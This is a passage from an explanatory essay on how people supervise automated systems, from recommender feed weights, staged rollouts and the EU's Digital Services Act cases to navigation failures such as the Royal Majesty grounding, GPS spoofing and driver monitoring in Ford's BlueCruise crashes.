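With the Omnipod 5, for example, the wearer can choose a glucose target within the manufacturer's fixed limits of 110 to 150 mg/dL, and can set different targets for different times of day. Before exercise, which lowers glucose, the wearer can switch on a mode that raises the target to 150 mg/dL and reduces insulin. A radiologist who finds the safety net too sensitive cannot adjust it in this way.

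The difference is partly due to how soon errors appear and whom they affect. The pump wearer sees within hours whether a new target suits her, and she bears most of the consequences herself. A mammography threshold affects thousands of people who had no part in setting it, and its worst errors may take two years to appear, so letting each reader adjust it during a shift would be reckless.

If the Omnipod 5 pump receives no glucose readings for 20 minutes, it stops adjusting to glucose and falls back to a steady background dose, at the wearer's programmed rate or its own recent rate, whichever is lower. It uses the lower rate because too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little usually does harm more slowly. This gives the wearer time to notice the alert, test her blood and decide what to do. The background dose does not cover meals, so she still has to dose for those herself.

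## Adjusting recommendation systems while they run

Staff who run a recommendation system change settings for millions of people at once, whereas someone who wears an insulin pump adjusts it only for themselves. Users also supervise their own feeds, using the controls the company provides.

### From predictions to a ranked feed

Facebook's feed is a convenient example because the company has described it publicly, and leaked documents fill in some of what it left out. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), a short explanation on Facebook's site, divides ranking into four elements: the inventory of posts available to a user, the signals that describe them, predictions of how the user will react, and a relevancy score for each post.

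The predictions come from machine-learning models. Facebook (2021), in *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*, mentions multitask learning, in which one neural network learns to predict several things together, such as a like and a comment. To get from these predictions to a score, a ranking system can multiply the probability of each reaction by a weight and add up the results:

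score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 4% and 2%. A like has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 15 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
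| Post B | 4% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.14 |

Post B ranks first when the comment weight is 15 and post A ranks first when it is 5, even though the user, the posts and the predictions are the same. The order flips at a weight of 6, where both posts score 0.16.

The weight a recommendation system gives a comment relative to a like is an operating parameter, like the threshold in a screening programme, but it is harder to set well. The right weight depends on what the company wants the feed to do, so the company can't check it through follow-up, as a hospital can when it eventually finds out which patients had cancer and counts its errors.

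After scoring, two kinds of rule can change the result. A filter removes a post from the list, and a demotion multiplies its score by a number below one. If staff suspect that post B was written to provoke angry comments and halve its score, it falls from 0.34 to 0.17 and ranks below post A. Any cut of more than about 26% would have the same effect on their order.

Demotion works less well on posts with high scores, which are often the ones it is most important to demote. A post with a 4% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment scores 1.24 at the higher weight, and after halving it still easily beats both A and B. Real scores vary far more. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of The Washington Post's analysis of leaked documents, an average post on Facebook scored a few hundred points, while some scored a billion or more. Cutting a score of a billion by 90% leaves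 100 million. The documents are several years old and Facebook adjusts its system constantly, so these numbers may no longer apply. The arithmetic is still a good reason to use a filter when a post must not appear at all.

### Facebook's weights after 2018

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. According to internal documents that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company responded that December with a plan to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which gave different point values to different reactions. Facebook introduced the metric publicly in January 2018. Gizmodo, which published some of the leaked documents, reports that Mark Zuckerberg said at the time that it would help prioritise personal connection.

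Publishers soon noticed the effect. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about it later in 2018. A BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals were struggling to find an audience, and Peretti blamed the new weights.

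BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, so Peretti was hardly a neutral witness. Still, his complaint is consistent with the formula, which gives a furious comment the same weight as a friendly one unless somebody builds a way to tell them apart. Facebook defended the change as a way to promote conversations between family and friends, which may well have been its purpose. But the system counted reactions, using weights that staff had chosen, and had no measure of whether a conversation was meaningful.

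From 2017, Facebook gave every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. According to The Washington Post, the company lowered the weight of the angry face in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. If that account is right, the company lost almost nothing by making the change and could have made it years earlier. Most of the three years went on gathering evidence and arguing about the change, which was itself trivial to make.

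### Trying a change on some of the users

Staff usually test a change to a live recommendation system on a small random group of users first. Before the test, they write down what they expect to improve. They also choose guardrail metrics, measurements that must not get worse, such as complaints, hidden posts, or views of material that moderators later remove. Then they give the new setting to perhaps 1% of users and compare them with similar users on the old one.

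If the results are good, staff release the change in stages, say to 10% of users, then half, then everyone, and check the guardrails at each stage. They may keep a small group on the old setting for several months to catch effects that take time to develop. If a guardrail fails, they roll back to the previous version. This can take minutes, but only if staff have kept the old version working and someone on duty has permission to restore it.

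A staged release limits how many people a bad change can reach. In a system with 100 million users, a fault that staff discover after a day reaches one million people if they released the change to 1% of users first, or all 100 million if they released it to everyone at once.

Small tests are much better at detecting benefits than rare harms. In an invented example, a new weight raises the share of users who open the app each day from 60% to 60.3%, but also raises the number who report seeing something disturbing from 10 to 12 per 100,000. Staff would need about 420,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first change at the usual standard of statistical significance, and about 4.3 million to have the same chance of detecting the second. A test with a million users in each group would almost certainly detect the rise in use, but would have only about a one in four chance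 of detecting the 20% rise in reports of disturbing experiences.

An engineer reading those results might accurately report that use is up and the guardrail shows no significant change, but releasing the new weight would still be a bad decision. Under a better rule, similar to the non-inferiority test in the MASAI screening trial, staff would release it only if the data ruled out, say, a 10% rise in reports. A test too small to rule out that rise would then delay the release, whereas the ordinary rule would allow it.

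Some effects don't appear in small tests. If 1% of users get a feed that favours comments, publishers have no reason to write differently, because 99% of their readers still have the old feed. Once everyone has the new feed, a publisher who provokes arguments gains readers across the whole platform. The kind of change Peretti described could therefore begin only after full release, when the new feed had already passed its test.

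Rollback restores the old weights, but it does not remove what the models learned from users' behaviour in the meantime. If someone spent a week watching videos that the faulty version recommended, her history still makes her appear interested in them. Staff may also have to exclude that period from the data.

### "Break glass" measures in 2020

Staged testing is too slow for a sudden crisis, so large platforms also keep measures they can apply to all users at once. Around the 2020 US election, Facebook used temporary changes it called "break glass" measures. In November 2020, The New York Times reported that one of these measures gave more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers, which made established outlets more prominent in the feed.

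The measures later complicated an experiment on social media feeds. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to give a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the election. These users spent less time on the platform than those who kept the usual algorithm. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

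In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Facebook's algorithm was not in its ordinary state, because the emergency measures were active during part of the experiment. Those measures reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feeds, so a reader could easily conclude by mistake that the ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

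This objection doesn't invalidate the basic comparison, since Guess and colleagues assigned users at random and measured a difference between the two feeds as they were at the time. It does weaken any conclusion about the algorithm in normal months. It also suggests that the emergency settings worked, which is mildly good news about supervision. The practical lesson for operators is to record when each emergency change starts and ends, and to tell whoever is analysing the data. Otherwise, analysts may later attribute results to the wrong version of the system.

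The experiment also found that in late 2020 a chronological list showed people more untrustworthy content than the algorithm did, so such a list is not necessarily a neutral fallback when the ranking goes wrong.

### Violent videos on Instagram Reels

In February 2025, Instagram's short-video feed, Reels, began recommending videos of people being beaten or killed. Users were the first to report this publicly. Duffy dates their reports to Tuesday 25 February in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, while CBS News dates them to Wednesday in *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*. On Thursday, Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and said it had fixed an error.

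The public part of the episode therefore lasted about two days. Meta did not explain the cause, so outsiders cannot tell when the fault began or exactly what the company changed. According to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025), some of the videos had millions of views, and Instagram declined to reveal the full scale of the problem.

Many of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, so Instagram had already recognised them as disturbing. The fault was probably in a later step, which should have used the label to keep the videos out of recommendations. If so, an obvious guardrail to watch was the share of recommended views that go to labelled videos. That share should normally be low and fairly steady, so a sudden jump would stand out long before a company could read through its users' complaints.

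Users could do little to protect themselves. PetaPixel reported that people saw gore even with Instagram's Sensitive Content Control at its strictest setting. Users who had chosen that setting had no reason to doubt it until the videos appeared. Such controls often depend on the same filters as the rest of the system, so they can fail when those filters do.

The repair was also narrow. In a later investigation, CBS News found that gore was still easy to find on Instagram. Advertisers banned from the platform, such as gambling sites and crypto apps, were paying graphic-content pages to embed promotions among the violent clips. This gave the pages a financial reason to keep posting, which correcting a technical error in the recommendations would not remove.

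### What users can control

A user is in some ways a better supervisor than the staff, because she sees the recommendations as they arrive and knows whether she wants them. But she often lacks causal power over the system.

On TikTok's "For You" feed, a user can mark a video "Not Interested", which should reduce similar videos. She can also block particular words with a keyword filter, or refresh the feed, which is meant to give her a new start. On platforms that offer topic controls, a user can ask for more or less of a subject without waiting for an unwanted video to appear. All of these controls compete with signals the user gives unintentionally, above all how long she watches.

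Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the "Not Interested" button with automated accounts on simulated Android phones. They trained each account to look interested in cooking, fitness or sports betting. The account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. The feed adapted fast, and sports betting made up 44.5% of the videos for accounts trained to look interested in it, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

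The researchers then copied these accounts by replaying their viewing history to TikTok's servers. The copies started with the same history, so differences between them would come mainly from what each did next. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history, and reaching it took only about ten presses per account over 200 videos.

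Across 15 longer runs, the button worked better than skipping in 10 and no better in the other 5. In the next stage, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic. Accounts that had only skipped such videos relapsed in 11 of the 15 runs, meaning that they received significantly more of them than a twin account that went on skipping. Accounts that had used the button relapsed in 5 of 15.

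Whether a relapse is a failure depends on the user. The feed should show more cooking videos to someone who has regained an interest in cooking, but if someone trying to stop gambling watches a few betting videos in a weak moment, showing her more goes against her earlier request. The viewing data may look the same in both cases. A control that stays in force until the user removes it would preserve her earlier decision, and a keyword filter comes closer to that than a button whose effect later viewing can outweigh. Kaplan and colleagues did not test filters or the refresh function, so their study does not show how well these work on TikTok.

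The accounts also behaved more consistently than people do. They rejected every video on the topic that their classifier recognised and never developed a new interest to replace the old one. Real users may not know the button exists, since TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video. Kaplan and colleagues say their results do not contradict users who complain that the button does nothing for them.

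Instagram's controls for teenagers did worse in 2026. Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66% of the safety tools they examined either did not work or were too hard for a young person to find (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). They also criticised how easily a teenager can dismiss a reminder to take a break. Meta replied that the reminder was working as intended, because young people may decide for themselves how long to stay, while parents can set strict limits. That is a fair description of a reminder, but it means that Meta should not count it as a safeguard for a teenager who cannot stop scrolling.

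### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, treats a recommendation system's settings as information that users and regulators have a right to know. Article 27, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires a platform to set out the main parameters of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions. The platform must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the main parameters.

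Under the article, a platform need not disclose the weights themselves. In the worked example, it could write that likes and comments both matter, and that comments matter more because they indicate conversation. Users would learn which signal matters more, but not whether a comment counts for 5 or 15, so they could not tell which post will come first.

The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. They must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to minors and to mental health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, such as changing the recommender. The guardrail metrics used by a supervisor inside the company may therefore become legal evidence, since a regulator may ask what the staff measured and what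 they did about it. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the authorities can demand an explanation of how a recommender's algorithms work and how the company tests them.

Independent auditors check compliance in different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares how auditors from the firm EY examined the options for changing a recommender. At YouTube, they compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the choice influenced the results. At Facebook and Instagram, they confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach, and their two reports are nearly identical although the platforms differ. The YouTube check is better because a button can be easy to find and have no effect. The paper criticises all these audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

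Article 36 of the Digital Services Act covers crises that seriously threaten public security or public health. The Act's preamble gives war, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as possible causes. In a crisis, the European Commission, acting on a recommendation from a board of national regulators, may require a very large platform to assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat and to take measures against it. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA* reproduces the article's text. The EU's negotiators added the article in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* calls the addition hasty and says it caused a stir in civil society.

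In 2020, Facebook itself decided when to turn its "break glass" emergency measures on and off. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act lets a public authority start that process. It is unlikely to be quick, because it needs a recommendation, a decision and an assessment before anything changes in the feed, so it suits a war better than a two-day fault like the one on Reels. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, in November 2025 the Commission was preparing a separate protocol for incidents and crises to improve coordination during large-scale information manipulation.

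### The European cases against TikTok, Meta and X

In the most direct case so far, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the concern as a "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who engages with videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it.

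Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports the Commission's view that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express wish to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, make the controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly, and stop using viewing time as a signal.

The audit by Kaplan and colleagues only partly fits this. Their accounts watched each unwanted video before marking it "Not Interested", and the topic still almost disappeared from the feed, so the button outweighed the viewing in that experiment. But the accounts pressed it every time, and a person who presses it once and then lingers over the next ten similar videos sends a very different mix of signals. The relapses also support the worry that later viewing can overwhelm an earlier objection. The audit makes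 it hard to claim that the button is useless, but the Commission's point about ordinary users remains plausible, though unproven.

Disabling viewing time would also be a bigger change than it sounds, because an effective order would have to cover two uses of it. A platform could set the weight on predicted viewing time to zero and still use a person's viewing history to predict what she will like, so its recommendations might still lead her down a rabbit hole.

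TikTok calls the finding "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct and intuitive control, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company can now examine the file and respond. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Two other open cases concern both the ranking and the features around it. In February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) set out objections to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender together. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission wants effective screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender, and TikTok says it will challenge the findings by every means available. In July, the Commission made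 similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. It objected that time reminders are easy to dismiss and that parental controls take parents time and some technical skill. Meta disputes the findings and points to its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night or cap its use at 15 minutes a day.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty for a very large platform under the Act. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) analyses the decision. The fine was for X's misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its restrictions on researchers' access to data, not for its recommender. Ranking comes up in passing, because paying subscribers get more prominent replies and those who pay more get a larger boost.

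### Easy to stop, slow to recognise

Switching off a recommendation system is technically easy, because a simple list can replace it. It is commercially difficult because the company sees use fall within hours, while the benefit goes to people it may not be able to identify. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that a senior EU official admitted the finding against TikTok was aimed at its engagement-based business model.

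It is far harder to know when to stop the recommendations. One violent video is shocking by itself, so Instagram's users could identify the Reels error after scrolling for a few minutes. But a single video about dieting is usually harmless, and any harm comes from seeing many of them.

Averages hide this kind of harm. Suppose dieting videos make up 5% of everyone's feed, and after a change they rise to 40% for one user in a hundred and stay at 5% for the rest. The platform average rises only to 5.35%, which an engineer watching it would probably take for a seasonal trend. If she watched the 1% of users with the most concentrated feeds instead, she would see an eightfold increase.

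Engagement metrics are misleading here because they can rise when users are worse off. A person who cannot stop watching videos that make her miserable visits often and stays for a long time, so she looks like a satisfied customer on a dashboard that counts time spent. The model also trains on her behaviour, so the system will tend to recommend more of the same videos, and the additional hours she watches will seem to show that the recommendations were right.

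Staff therefore need evidence other than engagement. They can ask users whether they are glad they saw what the system recommended, compare people who use the controls with people who give up on them, and run test accounts like those of Kaplan and colleagues every time the ranking changes. Surveys are slow and many people ignore them, and test accounts cannot show whether a week of videos about weight loss makes a person feel worse. Anyone with the right permission at TikTok could presumably change the weight on viewing time in an afternoon, but the Commission took more than two years after opening its investigation of TikTok to reach a preliminary finding about the feed, which TikTok still disputes.

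## Supervising route guidance, autopilots and driver assistance from on board

Drivers can see whether the road ahead exists, but nobody can directly see whether a recommendation feed is making people miserable. Crews of ships and aircraft can also check their instruments against a coastline, a buoy or a radio beacon. These checks catch errors only if the people on board make them.

### How route guidance chooses a road

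Route guidance software treats the road network as a set of junctions joined by stretches of road. It gives each stretch a weight, usually the expected travel time, sometimes with penalties for tolls or awkward turns, and looks for the path with the lowest total.

The classic method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the car's position. At each step, it takes the junction with the lowest total so far, fixes that total, and checks whether going through that junction gives any of its neighbours a lower total. It stops when it has fixed the total for the destination. Commercial systems use faster variants of this method.

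Suppose a driver has to cross a small town (the figures are invented). High Street leads from the start to a fork in 5 minutes. From the fork, a hill road reaches the destination in 12 minutes, and a toll link reaches a bridge in 2 minutes. Crossing the bridge and driving on to the destination takes 6 minutes. A ring road also goes from the start to the bridge in 9 minutes.

| Route | Normal traffic | Queue adds 8 minutes at the bridge | Driver avoids tolls |
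|---|---|---|---|
| High Street, toll link, bridge | 13 minutes | 21 minutes | Excluded |
| Ring road, bridge | 15 minutes | 23 minutes | 15 minutes |
| High Street, hill road | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |

In normal traffic, the system chooses the toll link and the bridge. A queue at the bridge slows both routes that cross it, so the hill road becomes the quickest. Any delay of more than 4 minutes there would have the same effect. If there is no queue but the driver asks to avoid tolls, the ring road is best.

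The driver can also ask the system to avoid ferries or motorways, or add a stop. If she rejects a new route or drives another way, she overrides the system's choice but doesn't change the weights it uses to compare routes.

For example, a driver at the fork sees a sign saying that the bridge is closed and takes the hill road. After one minute, the system calculates that she has 11 minutes left if she continues but 9 if she turns back and crosses the bridge, so it tells her to turn round. It will repeat this until she has driven for two minutes, when the hill road becomes quicker. To stop the instructions sooner, she would have to report the closure or add a stop further up the hill, and she should not do either while driving.

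### What the map leaves out

If a flood destroys the bridge overnight and nobody reports it, the software still assigns the crossing a travel time of 6 minutes. This is a silent error because the display looks the same as it did the day before. The driver has to discover it from a barrier, a sign or the missing bridge itself, which may be hard to see at night.

In December 2012, police in Victoria, Australia, warned people not to use Apple Maps to reach the town of Mildura, which it placed in a national park about 70 km from its real position. Police had found several motorists stranded in the park, some for up to 24 hours without food or water, in a region where the temperature can reach 46°C. Changing the route settings would not have helped, because the software was routing correctly to a destination that was in the wrong place on its map. A paper map or the road signs to Mildura would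 have shown the mistake.

Live traffic data can also mislead. During the wildfires around Los Angeles in December 2017, the city's police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were sending some of them towards streets near the fires. Software that estimates shorter travel times when traffic is light will tend to favour a road that other drivers have fled. The driver can see smoke but may not know which other roads are safe, so she also needs information from the emergency services.

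### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A ship's officers have more training than most drivers and more instruments to compare. On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

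An autopilot was steering the ship along a programmed track, using its GPS position to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The cable crossed an area where people sometimes walked, so someone may have tripped over it, but investigators could not establish the cause.

Without satellite signals, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen roughly 3 inches high. The officers all knew what the letters meant, but none noticed them until after the grounding. The unit could trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the makers of the autopilot had not programmed the autopilot to detect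 that mark.

So the autopilot continued to steer by an estimated position as if it were a satellite position, while the wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest. The error grew to 17 miles over about 33 and a half hours, or half a mile an hour. Because the ship averaged nearly 19 knots, it was only about one and a half degrees off course, far too little for anyone on the bridge to feel.

To catch bad position data, the autopilot sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from its own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS unit was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log. They agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

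On earlier voyages, poor GPS reception had usually set the alarm off, so its silence reassured the officers. The NTSB suggested that they had stopped watching the main indicator, the letters on the GPS screen, and come to rely on the backup alarm instead. Wiener and Curry had described this pattern in aviation in 1980 and called it "primary/backup inversion".

| Check | Where its information came from | What happened |
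|---|---|---|
| Position alarm | Two calculations that used the same compass and speed log | It stayed silent |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | The GPS unit | They matched the planned track |
| Loran-C receiver | Radio stations on land | Officers did not compare it systematically with the GPS |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Officers had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 |
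| Radar | Echoes from land and buoys | The second officer used a 6-mile range, too short to show Nantucket |
| Lookouts | Their own eyes | They reported unexpected lights and discoloured water, and the second officer did nothing |

The master visited the bridge often and required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. But the officers copied the coordinates from the GPS unit, so the paper chart would always match the electronic map and was no independent check on the autopilot.

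The depth alarm was independent. Set to its usual 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The Loran-C receiver showed the correct position when the ship was on the shoal, and investigators found no sign that it had failed earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 pm and 6 pm that day and found a difference of about one mile to the southeast. But if the GPS error grew by half a mile an hour, the ship would by then have been about 14 miles west-southwest of its GPS position, so his testimony is hard to reconcile with a working receiver.

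An independent source also helps little if the supervisor uses the system to interpret it. At about 6:45 pm the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from that one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly. The echo did not depend on the GPS, but he used the GPS position to decide which buoy it was. He then told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, without mentioning that he had identified it only by radar.

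The second officer never found the next buoy. When the master asked, he said he had seen it, because the GPS showed the ship on its track.

### A source the system does not control

In practice, a supervisor needs at least one source of information that does not depend on the system she is supervising. She has to consult it regularly and interpret it without the system's help. Multiple screens do not necessarily provide such a source, since the Royal Majesty had several displays that all repeated the same mistake.

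A ship's crew can test in advance how the loss of GPS would appear on the bridge by disconnecting the antenna in port and noting which displays change. On the Royal Majesty, this would have produced a short chirp and a few letters on a small screen. The same test is useful for any supervised system, because it shows which of the things the supervisor looks at would change if the main input became wrong.

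Independent sources are often less precise than the system they check. Near Bermuda, the officers expected Loran-C and GPS positions to differ by up to a mile even when both were working. The error grew by half a mile an hour, so an officer might have needed three or four hours to be confident that something was wrong. That would still have left more than a day to correct the course, so a fairly crude check would have been enough.

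### Jammed and falsified satellite signals

The Royal Majesty lost its satellite signal by accident, but ships now also lose theirs through deliberate interference. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise, so a receiver cannot calculate its position. Spoofing transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. The two often go together. In Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, explains that a jammed receiver loses the real satellites, searches for anything that resembles them and locks on to the stronger false signals.

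On 28 February 2026, within a day of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to the maritime intelligence company Windward. The ships' systems showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, as Hunt reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (2026). Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, with each disruption typically lasting three to four hours. The totals differ so much that the two companies are probably counting different things.

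An officer whose ship appears to be at an airport knows at once that the position is wrong. The error is easier to notice than the Royal Majesty's slow drift, but she still has to find out where the ship is. Other crews may also see the ship in the wrong place, because ships broadcast their satellite positions to one another through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to avoid collisions.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. Its AIS position had jumped around beforehand and at one point was about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* attributes the grounding to spoofing that disoriented the crew, and reports that the salvage operation took more than five weeks. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*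 notes that the owner had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause. The explanation is plausible, but AIS data show only which positions the ship was broadcasting, not whether the officers believed them or what else they checked.

A less serious case occurred near Los Angeles on 29 January 2026, when seven ships approaching Long Beach reported GPS outages by radio within an hour. One container ship's recorded speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. All the ships reached port safely in clear weather. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026), an opinion article, quotes harbour committee minutes that identify a GPS test as the likely cause. Supervision worked as it should, because the crews noticed the failure and could see where they were going, but the conditions were easy and the worst jumps lasted only a few minutes.

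People may ignore a warning because they blame it on faulty equipment. In May 2022, the ship Rosco Poplar nearly ran aground off Bond Reef in Queensland while its GPS was malfunctioning. A traffic operator on shore received an unusual grounding alert and judged it to be an error, so the pilot and crew got no timely advice, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Near grounding of Rosco Poplar, off Bond Reef, Hydrographers Passage, Queensland*. The operator had some reason to distrust the display, but a radio call asking the crew to check their position would have taken very little effort, and dismissing a true alert could have led to the loss of the ship.

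In October 2026 the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency advised mariners to practise finding their position by radar, landmarks, stars and dead reckoning, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. Officers need practice because these methods are slow and those who have satellites seldom need them. Dead reckoning was the source of the error on the Royal Majesty, but it is a good method when the officer knows she is using it and corrects it whenever she can see a landmark.

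Airline crews can compare GPS with an inertial reference system, which calculates movement from accelerometers and gyroscopes and needs no radio signal. Over land, they can also use the distance and direction to ground beacons. But many navigation computers combine the GPS and inertial positions, so a false GPS signal can corrupt the result. To make a useful comparison, the crew needs the inertial position without GPS corrections. Comparing GPS with the combined position would repeat the mistake in the Royal Majesty's alarm.

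### What the driver does at Level 2

In cars with driver assistance, the driver's own view of the road is an excellent independent source of information, but getting the driver to use it is difficult. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the level largely determines when the driver may look away.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road constantly and takes over whenever the system fails. She is responsible for detecting silent errors herself. At Level 3, the driver may look away while the system is driving but has to take over when it issues a takeover request, so she depends on the system to detect its own limits.

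Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system. The driver chooses a cruising speed and a following distance, and can take her hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph. On other roads with suitable lane markings, the system works only with her hands on the wheel. An optional function sets the speed according to the posted limit, but lets her choose up to 20 mph above it. She can also switch off automatic emergency braking until she next starts the car, and BlueCruise will still work.

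The most important limitation, which is not among these settings, is that above 65 mph the cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have only ever detected as stationary. Ford chose this because at long range the sensors may misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is dangerous too. The compromise is reasonable, but the owner's manual for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E did not mention the limitation. A driver who sees the car slow down for moving traffic every day could easily assume that it would also stop for a broken-down vehicle.

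Two Ford Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles in early 2024, killing three people. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports speeds of about 75 mph in San Antonio and 72 mph in Philadelphia, both above the 65 mph cut-off. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate. Ford said it would not expect such systems to recognise a stationary car reliably at that speed at night. In practice, only the drivers could have prevented the crashes, and neither driver braked or steered away.

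### How a car monitors its driver

Cars have two common ways to check that the driver is paying attention. A sensor in the steering column can detect the small forces from her hands, but a weight hung on the wheel can produce the same signal, and the sensor gives little information about where she is looking. A camera pointed at her face can estimate the direction of her gaze.

The Mach-E's camera system issued a warning when the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds. If she did not look back, the warnings became more urgent, and the car eventually slowed to about 6 mph or stopped. But a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer.

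In principle, a driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, spending 96% of the time not watching the road. At 75 mph, the car travels about 160 metres in each 4.8-second period.

The San Antonio driver came close to this pattern. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three short glances. The system classified him as attentive throughout. He told police he was following directions to a charging station, and the NTSB concluded that the navigation display had probably distracted him. He was trying to supervise the route guidance and the driver assistance at once, which required looking in different directions.

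In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver looking towards the windscreen, with an object in her hand that was probably a phone. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held above the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the road. It measured the direction of his eyes correctly but could not detect the phone in the way. It also could not detect impairment, and the Philadelphia driver had been drinking. She was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, where hands-free driving was still available.

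NTSB compared Ford's system with the requirements of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings.

| | Mach-E in the two crashes | Euro NCAP requirement for a top rating |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
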